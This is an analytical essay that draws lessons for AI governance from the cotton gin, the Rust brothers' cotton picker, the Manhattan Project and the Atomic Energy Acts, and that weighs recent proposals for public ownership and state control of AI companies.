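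The new gin used rows of wire teeth on a turning cylinder to drag the cotton through slits in a metal plate, which sheared off the seeds. A rotating brush then swept the fibre from the teeth. The machine was much faster than a roller gin, but it tore the fibres and made them harder to spin, and textile manufacturers complained. A mechanic named Hodgen Holmes replaced the wires with circular saws, which lasted longer, and patented the change in 1796. The Henry Ford's *Hidden Histories of the Cotton Gin* (2021) gives Holmes a much earlier claim, in a document that it says President Washington signed on 24 March 1789. But Washington did not take office until 30 April, so at least one detail of that account is wrong.

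AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* tried to measure how much Whitney's machine improved on earlier gins, as part of a search for sudden jumps in technology that might hold lessons for AI. The researchers collected claims about how many pounds of cotton a person could gin in a day and discarded those that seemed unreliable, including Whitney's own. They concluded that his gin equaled 10 to 25 years of progress at the earlier rate, a moderate advance, but warned that the data are poor.

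Their main source was Angela Lakwete's *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003), still the fullest account of the machine. Lakwete found that roller gins competed with saw gins for decades, and that some growers kept their foot gins until the mid-1860s. If the saw gin had been far better for everyone, those growers would have switched sooner.

Ron also argues against the legend on the grounds that the United States was already Britain's largest supplier of cotton by 1802, long before Whitney's gin could have had much effect. This argument is less convincing, because AI Impacts quotes a history of farming in Mississippi in which John Hebron Moore reports a new gin on almost every plantation there by 1800. Mississippi was only one part of the cotton country, but planters there clearly didn't need decades to adopt the machine.

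The evidence about British demand is stronger. British inventors had mechanised yarn production, and from about 1785 their factories needed much more raw cotton. In 1792 the market lost its largest supplier, the French colony of Saint-Domingue, and prices rose steeply. In a book quoted in *Rest Easy Mr Whitney* (elektratig, 2008), the economic historian Gavin Wright concludes that demand was the main reason American cotton production grew. He calls the traditional story "a storybook formula hardy enough to have survived fresh debunking in every generation". High prices also drew many inventors, including Whitney, to the problem of ginning.

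Production figures are consistent with this view, but they don't prove it. AI Impacts found that cotton output was growing rapidly just before the gin arrived in 1793 and stayed on a similar path afterwards. Acemoglu and Johnson report that the South grew 1.5 million pounds of cotton in 1790, 36.5 million in 1800 and 167.5 million in 1820. That increase looks like the gin's effect, but AI Impacts also found that exports in 1790 were unusually low, so a comparison that begins in that year exaggerates the change. The gin could still have been important, because planters had to clean all the extra cotton to keep expanding, and growth might have slowed without a faster gin.

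Another assumption in the legend is that slavery was dying out for economic reasons. The historian Paul Finkelman disagreed in 2013, writing in a sentence quoted by Evans-Lao that slaves were "a profitable investment before the cotton gin" and more profitable after it. Literary Hub's *Inside the Political Economy of New World Slavery* cites Joyce Chaplin's estimate that planters in Georgia, South Carolina and Florida earned between 8% and more than 37% a year on their investments from 1768 to 1810. Part of that period falls after the gin, so the estimate doesn't prove on its own that slavery was profitable before it, but it gives no sign that slavery was about to collapse.

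### Who gained from the gin

Much of the legend came from a lawsuit that Whitney and his business partner, Phineas Miller, fought over the saw gin. Miller claimed that Whitney's patent implicitly covered saws, though it didn't mention them. To win sympathy, he also argued that cotton could never have succeeded in much of the South without Whitney. According to Commonplace, the judge largely accepted this argument and repeated it in his decision.

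Lakwete identifies him as Judge Johnson. Acemoglu and Johnson also quote a Judge Johnson of Savannah, who praised Whitney because, he said, Southerners had paid their debts and their land had tripled in value. They use the quotation to show that white people took the gains. It is good evidence of that, but weaker evidence that the gin produced those gains, because the judge was repeating Whitney's argument and Whitney had a patent to defend.

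Whitney won the case and held the legal right to the machine, but others took most of the profit. A good mechanic could build a gin after seeing one, or even drawings of one, and planters had strong reasons to order copies. Whitney was still fighting in the Georgia courts in 1803, according to Invention & Technology's *The Man Who Made Cotton King*, and he later remarked that an invention could be so valuable as to be worthless to its inventor. By the time he won, he was deeply in debt and had already turned to making muskets for the army.

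Slavery expanded even though the cotton gin's inventor failed to capture the profits and gin makers competed with one another, which makes it hard to blame the harm on private control of the technology. Cheap, widely available gins may even have sped up the expansion, because a monopolist charging high fees would have priced some planters out.

Wright (2022), in *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy*, considers an American South where slavery was illegal and free family farmers settled the land, as in the free states. He argues that such a region would not necessarily have grown less cotton. The slave states discouraged immigration, invested too little in transport and failed to educate most of their people. If this is right, British mills and better gins explain why the South grew so much cotton, while the law of slavery explains who had to grow it and how they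 lived. Nobody can observe this alternative South, so this is an argument about what was possible. Baptist gives enslaved workers a much larger part in creating the modern economy than Wright does, but both pay more attention to the system of labour than to the machine.

Government also supplied the land. A curator at The Henry Ford museum links the demand for more cotton to the removal of Indian nations from the Southeast in the 1830s and 1840s.

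The popular lesson is therefore only partly right. A machine that makes one step of production cheaper can increase the demand for labour at the other steps, and if the law lets employers coerce workers, that demand can make the workers' lives worse. But the evidence does not support the claim that the cotton gin revived slavery when it was dying out.

The narrower lesson supports only part of what Acemoglu and Johnson recommend. Cotton is a good example of why they want stronger institutions for sharing gains. But they also want inventors to favour technologies that make workers more productive over those that replace them, and the gin raised demand for field workers, who suffered more as a result. Noahpinion, in *Book review*, is not persuaded that anyone needs to steer innovation away from automation, and cotton gives no reason to disagree.

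The lesson also may not fully apply to AI. Data labellers often have little power to bargain, as Evans-Lao says, but they can quit, and some can vote or join a union, so a rise in demand for their work should raise their pay at least somewhat. When demand for cotton rose, planters faced no such pressure to pay the people they owned.

### The Rust brothers' cotton picker

Even with the gin, cotton in the United States was picked by hand until the middle of the twentieth century. John and Mack Rust, brothers from Texas who had picked cotton as boys, set out to build a machine to do it. Unlike Whitney, they tried to control how their machine would affect workers. Dylan Matthews's 2026 essay *Rust and Boll* compares John Rust with Dario Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic. Both were technically gifted, held strong moral convictions and saw a company as a way to improve society.

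Cotton picking was much harder to mechanise than wheat harvesting. A reaper can cut down the whole wheat plant, but cotton bolls, the pods that hold the fibre, often open at different times on the same bush. Between 1850 and 1930, hundreds of people tried to build a picker, using suction tubes, electrically charged belts and rows of teeth that stripped the plant. A more promising design used spindles, which reached into the boll and drew the fibre out. John Rust remembered that cotton stuck to his hands when it was wet with dew, and in the late 1920s he and Mack began to build a machine with wet spindles.

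Their machine picked one bale in a day at Waco, Texas, in 1931, and five in a day at a Mississippi research station in 1933. Matthews writes that the 1931 machine was 75 times faster than a person, but his figures give that result only for the 1933 test. A bale required 1,500 pounds of picked cotton and a worker picked about 100 pounds a day, so one bale a day was 15 times a worker's output and five bales were 75 times. Time's *Picker Problems* reports that in another demonstration the machine picked 400 pounds in an hour, which would have taken a worker about four days.

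In 1935 an article in *The American Mercury* brought the mechanical cotton picker to wide attention and caused alarm across the South. A Mississippi newspaper urged that the picker and its plans be sunk in the river. E. H. Crump, the political boss of Memphis, called for a ban. Some of the alarm was fear of unemployment and some was racism, since editors dreaded what Black workers would do with free time.

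The Rusts were socialists and shared the concern about unemployment. They offered control of the picker's marketing to the Southern Tenant Farmers Union, which couldn't afford to accept. They also considered leasing the machine only to planters who paid a minimum wage, limited working hours, gave up child labour and allowed workers to bargain collectively. If a planter broke the agreement, the brothers would take the picker back. In *Harper's* in 1936, the journalist Robert Kenneth Straus pointed out that these terms would create a market for a rival picker that came without conditions. The Rusts came to agree and abandoned the plan.

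Next, in 1938, they set up a foundation. They intended it to own the patents and all the company's stock, and to spend the profits on retraining and relief for sharecroppers who lost their work. Sharecroppers were tenants who farmed a planter's land in return for part of the crop. Nobody at the foundation or the company, including the brothers, was to earn more than ten times the pay of the lowest-paid employee. John Rust had told the *Daily Worker*, a Communist newspaper, in 1936 that such help would be "mere drops in the bucket".

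The foundation never owned the invention because the company failed first. In 1939 the Rusts planned to build six pickers, but none was ready when the harvest began. One reached the fields late in the season and had serious faults. The brothers ran out of money before they could fix them, and the company went bankrupt. The historian Donald Holley partly blames John's perfectionism, because John wanted to redesign the mechanism when he might have used stronger materials.

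In December 1942 International Harvester, a large maker of farm machinery, unveiled a picker with barbed spindles. John Rust had considered barbs but decided they would never let go of the cotton. He later designed a new picker and licensed it to other manufacturers, who had built about 3,500 by 1953. International Harvester had sold 8,857 by the end of that year.

### Why planters waited

A better-run Rust company might still have found few customers in the 1930s. Matthews reports that planters in Mississippi paid an average of 57 cents per 100 pounds to have cotton picked by hand in 1940. Analysts at International Harvester estimated that a machine was cheaper only when hand-picking cost about $2.50 per 100 pounds. A planter who switched to a machine would therefore have paid nearly $2 more per 100 pounds.

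The Rusts' demonstrations made the economics look better than this. Time reported that their picker cost $1 an hour to run, which at 400 pounds an hour comes to 25 cents per 100 pounds, less than half the wage for hand-picking. But that figure excludes the price of the machine. Planters also had to consider the leaves and twigs in the cotton, which reduced its value.

The war raised wages, as the army drafted young men and factories offered better pay to many of those who remained. The rate for picking rose to $1.10 in 1941 and $2.80 in 1948, which was above the break-even point. International Harvester began mass production in 1949, once wartime steel shortages had passed. Wisconsin Historical Society's *Experimental Cotton Harvester* likewise attributes the earlier delay to economic and social conditions. Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* explains that plant breeders also helped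 by developing varieties that ripened all at once and carried their bolls higher off the ground. Machines picked almost none of the crop in 1948 and 96% of it by the late 1960s. Time's *Cotton Milestone* described the change as "more evolutionary than revolutionary".

Government policy had begun to push sharecroppers off the land well before that. In 1933 the Agricultural Adjustment Administration, a New Deal agency, paid farmers to plough up part of their cotton to raise its price, so planters needed fewer tenants. The law required them to "endeavor in good faith" to let tenants stay, but Alger Hiss, then a lawyer at the agency, warned that nobody could enforce such wording. Between 1930 and 1940, before anyone sold cotton pickers in large numbers, the share of cropland in the Mississippi Delta farmed by tenants fell from 81.9% to 58.2%. Economic historians estimate that a 10% increase in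 a farm's payments reduced its number of sharecroppers by 1.4% to 1.9%.

*The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (Peterson and Kislev, 2009) sets out two explanations for why workers left the farms: the machine pushed them out, or better wages elsewhere pulled them away. The figures for the 1940s favour the second. If machines had been replacing pickers, pay for hand-picking should have fallen, but it rose almost fivefold in eight years. Matthews concludes that the disaster people feared did not happen because most of the workers had already left.

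That conclusion is less certain for the 1950s and 1960s. Living History Farm estimates that machines cut the labour on an acre of cotton from 125 hours to 25, and that each two-row picker replaced about 80 people. Some families were still picking by hand when the machines came, and wages up to 1948 cannot show how they fared afterwards.

### Matthews's lesson for Anthropic

Matthews's main lesson from the bankruptcy is that a well-meaning firm must succeed commercially before it can use its position for good. He notes that Anthropic makes this argument when it defends less strict policies on risk, saying that if it went too far alone, it would stop being competitive and other developers would not adopt its practices. But if high standards make success less likely, Matthews argues, the firm will probably have to sacrifice some of them to win. He infers that for-profit businesses cannot do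 much good that would not have happened without them.

The Rusts' story supports the first step of this argument, because their foundation needed profits to pay for retraining and there were none. It gives much less support to the claim that standards make a firm lose its market, because the brothers dropped the conditional leases before any planter had to accept them. The plan to put all the stock in a foundation may have discouraged investors, but Matthews offers no evidence that it did. The company clearly had an unreliable machine and too little money, at a time when hand labour cost less than a quarter of the break-even price. A company with the same picker and no such standards would probably have failed too.

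Failure was also normal in this business. None of the designs tried between 1850 and 1930 caught on, even with money from firms as large as International Harvester, and there is no reason to think that most of their inventors had promised to look after sharecroppers. Testing whether high standards make firms fail would require comparing companies with similar products and funding, some with such standards and some without. A single bankruptcy can refute the idea that good intentions and a careful charter are enough, but it can't show how often such companies fail or why.

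The Rusts' case doesn't support the inference about for-profit businesses in general. A company under heavy competition may have no money to spare for its principles, but one with a secure lead often has some. Western Union could easily have afforded to treat competing news services fairly but chose not to. Once a fortune is at stake, a well-meaning firm that wins may break promises it could afford to keep. The Rusts never had a fortune, so it is unknown whether a foundation and a pay cap would have held them to their word.

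Straus's objection to the leases is more useful for AI than the bankruptcy, because it explains how competition undermines voluntary standards. A planter who disliked the Rusts' conditions could wait for another manufacturer's picker, just as a customer who dislikes one AI company's restrictions can go to a competitor. A law requiring every cotton planter to pay a minimum wage would have applied whichever machine the planter bought, so the Rusts would have lost no sales by supporting it. They did ask for state and federal help in introducing the picker. But the government would also have had to enforce a wage law, and it failed to enforce its request that planters keep their tenants.

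## The view that the state should take charge: the Manhattan Project

From 1942 to 1945, the US government took complete charge of developing atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, which designed, built and tested them under army command. Writers on AI cite the project for three conflicting purposes. Some want the government to finance a crash programme carried out mostly by private companies. Others want the public to own or control those companies. A third group cites the project as a warning about states racing to build dangerous technology in secret.

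### One product for one customer

In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged President Roosevelt to look into the military uses of uranium fission, and a small committee studied the subject for several years without achieving much. Promising calculations from Britain then persuaded officials to expand the work, and the Army Corps of Engineers took it over in 1942. *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that in December 1942 the science administrator Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt to expect the project to cost $400 million. It ended up costing about $2 billion. Employment peaked in June 1944 at around 125,000 people, nearly one in a thousand Americans, and most of them did not know what they were making.

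American output totalled about $820 billion from 1942 to 1945, so the project used roughly a quarter of one per cent of it. The same share of today's output would be about $75 billion a year.

Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the project's spending. About 80% went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, where huge plants produced the uranium and plutonium. This was mostly construction and manufacturing, and private companies did much of it. DuPont built and ran the Hanford plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the sites, and Zhang (2025) points out in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* that it also controlled the patents. The government was the only customer for the bombs, so no contractor had a market to protect when the war ended.

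### Calls for a crash programme

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) lists a "Manhattan Project-like program" first among its ten key recommendations. The program would aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any kind of mental work. The commission wanted the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for government orders, which suppliers must fill before any others. Neither step would transfer a company, model or patent to the government, so the program would combine public money with private ownership, unlike the wartime project, which the government both funded and owned.

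AGI is also a vaguer goal than a bomb. The commission defines AGI as systems that equal or exceed human ability in every cognitive domain, but adds that they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system that worked as well as an ordinary chemist, lawyer and accountant would meet the first condition but not the second.

Energy secretary Chris Wright made his "Manhattan Project 2" remark at Oak Ridge on 28 February 2025, with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman beside him. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*, scientists from nine national laboratories spent that day testing AI models at an event that included OpenAI and Anthropic. The policy Wright announced was more modest than the phrase. He planned to promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI, according to WPLN's *We’re at the start of Manhattan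 Project 2*.

President Trump used the comparison again on 24 November 2025, when he ordered a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models in one platform. Researchers will use it on at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The mission aims to speed up science rather than build AGI, and it has no single product whose completion would end the work.

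Zhang argues that the order shows how far the American state has declined since the 1940s, from owner of the technology to waiting customer. The order partly supports this, since it requires the energy secretary to look for computing resources "available through industry partners" and to write policies on who will own and sell inventions made under the mission. But Zhang also takes the order to mean that the government must obtain access to companies' proprietary data. In the order, "secure access" means protected access for users of the platform, and the government contributes data of its own, including federal collections that Trump calls the largest in the world.

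Zhang is right that the order came without money, but some has followed. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions from more than 15 agencies. Much of this is not new spending. According to the Institute for Progress' *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, most of the funding for teams working on the chosen problems comes from the Energy Department's regular annual budget. Even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in a single year, it would be about a fifteenth of what the Manhattan Project received as a share of national output.

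The comparison with the Manhattan Project may matter more for regulation than for spending. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that advocates of AI use it to make any limit on corporate power look unpatriotic. If they do, the precedent weakens their case, because the wartime contractors accepted army supervision, gave up their patents and could not talk about their work.

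### Proposals for public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most detailed plan for public ownership on 18 June 2026. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on the largest AI companies. It would apply to companies with over $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A seven-member commission would manage the shares and use its votes to block decisions that harm the public. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Large companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations.

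The fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and a 5% yearly dividend would give each American a little over $1,000. His office adds that if the companies' value fell, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. That isn't quite right, because a fund that owns half of a company takes half of any fall in its value, even if the government paid nothing for the shares. The dividend would then shrink for people who had come to rely on it.

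In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders compares AI with oil and does not mention the Manhattan Project. Norway and Alaska put oil revenue into public funds, and he argues that AI companies have likewise drawn on a public resource by training their models on books, songs, code and conversations. His claim is about who deserves the profits, so it could be correct even if governments ran AI projects badly.

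Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, relies on a comparison with nuclear weapons and calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic under which, by his account, regulators would step in only when a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. His conclusion would be hard to resist if AI were purely a weapon, since nobody proposes private nuclear arsenals, but the companies he wants to nationalise also sell writing help and software tools to the public. A government that took them over would have to run that business, close it or sell it again, a choice the army never faced with the bomb.

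Some executives have encouraged the discussion. Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, said early in 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, but added that this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", as Futurism reported. By July he was suggesting that leading AI companies give the government 5% of their equity, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir has been telling other technology leaders that nationalisation is coming, according to Fortune (2026). Trump answered "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His former AI adviser David Sacks opposes government equity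 and warned against nationalisation, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (2026) suggest that AI companies offer the state their stock because they expect to get back more than they give, since a government that owns AI stock has a reason to adopt policies that raise its price. Schneier and Sanders would rather tax the industry's energy use and build publicly run AI. But in August, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argued that the US should take over both companies if investors abandon them.

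A 5% stake would give the public a small part of the profits while leaving the companies in charge. The senator's bill would give the public a share of both ownership and profits, and a vote on major decisions. Only full nationalisation would resemble the arrangement of 1942.

### The bomb as a warning

In *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, published by Common Dreams, Eric Ross uses the same history to argue that no one should race to build AI. He presents the project as a cautionary tale about science serving state power, and lists people close to the work who saw the danger early. The first technical study of the bomb included a warning that its fallout would probably kill large numbers of civilians. Szilard drafted a petition against using the bomb on Japan. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign from the project on ethical grounds. Ross compares them to Geoffrey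 Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google and warned of existential risk.

Ross and Ackerman both think AI could kill on a huge scale, but they disagree about whom to fear. In 1945, a government dropped the bombs. If the danger comes from states competing with each other, nationalising AI would increase it. Ross instead wants a global effort to "democratize and demilitarize" technology, and draws on Rotblat's belief that science should be open and universal. That belief is hard to apply to AI because openness would help people outside the leading countries and companies examine powerful models, but would also let anyone with hostile intentions use them.

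Fear of a Nazi bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but Ross is right that Germany had given up any serious attempt to build one by the time the project gathered speed. Wellerstein agrees that the Germans explored the idea but never committed the resources to build a weapon. Because the Americans were wrong to believe that a rival was close behind, people who say that the United States must race China to AGI need good evidence about China's progress.

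### What secrecy did to the project

Wellerstein bases his objections on how the project was run, and most of them stem from its secrecy. Nobody publicly called for a Manhattan Project in the 1940s, because security officers would have silenced anyone who did. Roosevelt paid for the early research from special funds he controlled. Bush advised him that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy." When members of Congress, including then-Senator Harry Truman, asked where the money was going, officials told them to stop asking. Later, a few trusted politicians learned enough to approve the spending and keep their colleagues quiet.

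The secrecy hid a rise in cost to five times the first estimate, and it allowed the project's purpose to change with little debate. The bomb started out as a deterrent against Germany and became a weapon to use first against Japan. Fewer than a dozen people dealt with wartime policy on the bomb, and they never took seriously the Chicago scientists who tried to reopen the question. Congress and the public were kept out, but Stalin knew about the project because Soviet spies had penetrated it deeply.

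Wellerstein wrote in 2013, before governments treated AI as a strategic industry, but the argument still mostly holds because it is about secrecy rather than any particular technology. It applies less to AI proposals that include public oversight. The senator's commission would have members confirmed in public, and even the US-China Commission wants Congress to vote on the money. The danger would grow if a government programme seemed close to a decisive military advantage, because officials would then have much the same reasons as Bush to avoid questions. But private ownership doesn't guarantee openness. An AI company can also keep its research from Congress, and it can raise billions without an appropriations committee.

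### How the technical objections have aged

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina argued that AI lacked the conditions that let the project succeed. Some of their five objections have held up much better than others.

Their first objection was that by 1942 the project could rely on about half a century of atomic physics, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence, so a crash programme in AI would be a gamble. This objection is now much weaker, because AI companies have since built very powerful systems without a theory of intelligence. They found that larger models trained with more data and computing power are usually more capable. The physics was also less settled than the objection implies, since scientists discovered fission only at the end of 1938, less than four years before the army took over. The lack of a theory matters more for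 safety, because engineers who cannot explain a system will find it hard to predict when it will fail.

Martin and Halina also pointed out that the bomb was a well-defined problem. After the first test in New Mexico in July 1945, everyone involved knew they had succeeded. AGI has no equivalent test, as we can see from the US-China Commission's double definition. A programme without a clear end point is harder for Congress to control, because its managers can always say they need more time and money.

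On staffing, they objected that European scientists had fled to the United States in the 1930s and the war had then put almost all the relevant experts to work on one goal, whereas AI researchers worked for competing companies. They still do, and moving them into a government laboratory would require either very high pay or a degree of compulsion that few countries accept in peacetime.

The objection about money is out of date. Martin and Halina put the project's cost at about $30 billion in 2019 prices and found no AI programme close to that size. By late 2025 a single company, Amazon, had pledged up to $50 billion for AI and supercomputing infrastructure for American government customers alone. Only a state could pay for a bomb in 1942, but private firms can now finance AI on a larger scale, so a government can no longer gain control simply by being the only one able to pay.

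Finally, they thought fear of AI could not match fear of a Nazi bomb. American officials now speak of a race with China in similar terms, so the urgency exists, whether or not it is justified.

Martin and Halina accept one similarity, which is that the scientists who built the bomb did not get to decide how to use it. In the Franck Report, physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb in war and predicted an arms race, but they had no effect. AI researchers who would welcome a government project because they distrust their employers should consider that the people who build a model sometimes have a say in its release under private ownership, and might have none under military command.

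Writing in September 2026, when AI was already central to national strategy, Gibbons examines who makes such decisions. The American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and can do so from anywhere on Earth. Gibbons compares this with the power of AI company heads, each of whom can decide to release a model that other people may later use to cause harm on a very large scale. Many Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority. Members of Congress have proposed a law to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

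Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one individual so much responsibility. The comparison does not show that public control would solve the problem, since the president is a public official and the law gives him more unchecked power over nuclear weapons than any chief executive has over a company. A rule requiring several people to agree would help in both cases. Gibbons also argues that analysts have neglected the differences between nuclear safety and AI safety, and the effects of presenting AI as a new Manhattan Project. She mainly wants the government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race reduces that time.

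### The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954

The Army controlled the bomb as a wartime measure, and the project's managers began planning for peacetime before Hiroshima. In May 1945 the secretary of war appointed the Interim Committee, which oversaw the drafting of a law that reached Congress in October as the May–Johnson bill. The bill would have allowed serving officers to hold the top posts in atomic energy and set long prison terms for anyone who broke the secrecy rules. Scientists from the project went to Washington to lobby against it. Senator Brien McMahon proposed a civilian commission instead, and President Truman supported him.

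McMahon's first draft had a section on the "dissemination" of information. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and by the time the bill passed, that section was about the "control" of information. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It put five civilians in charge of the Atomic Energy Commission, with a committee of officers to advise them on military matters.

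The act gave the government ownership of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of the plants that produced it. All data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power automatically became secret, as "Restricted Data", unless the commission released them. This applied to private work too, so a weapon design that a physicist worked out at home, with no government money and no access to secret papers, would have been secret from the start. Lawyers later called such information "born secret".

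Marshall Herskovitz used this law to argue that public control had not cost the United States its lead. He was right that private companies still did much of the work, as General Electric did when it took over at Hanford under a government contract. But the record on the lead is mixed. Wellerstein finds that the wartime plants declined after 1945 and the American programme languished until the late 1940s, partly because the haste and secrecy of the war had left the country without a plan. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The act had also cut off Britain, a wartime partner, which later built its own bomb. The United States stayed ahead in the number and quality of its weapons, but it had started with a monopoly, the best plants and an undamaged economy. With those advantages, it might have kept its lead under several kinds of ownership.

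The public monopoly over civilian uses lasted eight years. Manufacturers and electricity companies wanted to build power stations, and other countries were working on their own. Eisenhower had promised in December 1953 to share peaceful nuclear technology with the world. In the summer of 1954, senators who preferred public power filibustered the bill to end the monopoly but failed to stop it.

| | Act of 1946 | Act of 1954 |
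|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | Government only | Government only |
| Power reactors | Government only, in practice | Companies may own and run them under licence |
| Fissile material | Government owns all of it | Government still owns it, but licensed companies may use it |
| Patents | None on weapons or on making fissile material | Still none on weapons, but allowed on civilian inventions |
| Information | Secret unless the commission releases it | Same rule, but cleared companies can get access |

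Early public control thus lasted for nuclear weapons but not for nuclear power. The most likely reason is that only the government bought bombs, so no company gained by challenging its monopoly, while thousands of towns and factories bought electricity. AI has hundreds of millions of paying and non-paying users, which makes it more like nuclear power than the bomb. If the government took over AI companies, businesses would probably soon ask Congress to let them back into the industry.

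The opening to private companies was only partial. The government owned nuclear fuel until 1964, and companies hesitated to build reactors until 1957, when Congress limited their liability for accidents. Most of the reactors they then built were of a type the navy had developed for submarines, so the state's early choices continued to influence the private industry.

The 1954 law also required the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote nuclear power and to make sure it was safe. Critics came to believe that promotion interfered with safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave responsibility for safety to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Senator Sanders's bill would create a similar conflict, because his commission would have to block harmful decisions at companies whose stock pays a dividend to every voter. Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe this problem,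 and the atomic case suggests it could arise even if no company tried to buy favours.

It was also much easier for the government to let companies into nuclear energy in 1954 than it would be to push companies out of AI now. In 1946 no shareholders had a claim on the bomb. The owners of AI companies have property rights, and the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The House committee that warned about the telegraph in 1842 had expected this difficulty. An ordinary law can move a technology from public to private control, but a move in the other direction may cost trillions of dollars or lead to years in court.

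### The failure of international control

While Congress debated domestic law, a State Department committee was working on a plan to give up the American monopoly. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee, and David Lilienthal led its expert advisers, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They published their report in March 1946.

The report's reasoning started from the limits of inspection. A uranium mine or a reactor can serve either peaceful or military purposes. If countries owned such facilities, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended, and any government that wanted to cheat would have a plausible excuse. The report proposed placing every dangerous activity, from mining uranium to producing plutonium, under an international authority. Nations could do only safe work, such as medical research. Any national uranium mine would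 then be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess at motives. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, it would still need time to build bombs, which would give the others warning.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union replied that countries should ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. It abstained when the UN's atomic commission voted on the plan that December. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

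Hatz reports several lessons that AI scholars have taken from the failure to agree on international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) blame growing Cold War hostility, unwillingness to give up sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring at home. By their account, governments were open to such radical ideas only briefly, from 1944 to 1951. They also find that secrecy made it harder for officials to think clearly and for governments to trust each other. The timing of American law supports them, since Truman signed an act that forbade sharing atomic information with any other country less than two months after Baruch had offered to share control of the technology.

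Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) put more weight on fairness. In their view, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Applied to AI, their argument implies that China is unlikely to accept any agreement that preserves an American lead. That inference is reasonable, but a fairer plan might have failed too. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, with help from its spies, and Stalin might not have accepted foreign control of Soviet mines on any terms.

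The reasoning in the Acheson–Lilienthal report may be more useful than the story of what happened to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, have revived its idea of international control for new technologies. For AI, the nearest counterpart to uranium is the advanced computer chip. A treaty could ban large unregistered clusters of chips, and inspectors could enforce it without knowing what anyone meant to do with them. But the report could offer nations a share of safe activities because it drew a fairly clear line between safe and dangerous ones. That line is harder to draw for AI, because the same cluster of chips can serve a hospital and then train a dangerous model.

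Ord (2022) argues that key ideas would leak even from a well-guarded AI project and keep rivals close behind. Although the Soviet Union had stolen designs, it didn't test a bomb until 1949, four years after the first American test, because it still had to produce plutonium. A thief who copies a finished AI model needs only enough chips to run it, so the gap between rivals could be much shorter than in the 1940s.

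### Secrecy by law and secrecy by choice

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. The *New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team.

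Under the 1946 act, a discovery about atomic weapons was secret from the moment someone made it, a public commission decided when to release it, and a person who published without permission could go to prison. In the cryptography case, the two companies say they decided what to withhold. That is quicker and more flexible than a statute, and it lets the people who understand the findings judge what is dangerous. But it also depends on the companies' goodwill, and their example would not bind the next company to find such a weakness, which could publish it, sell it or use it.

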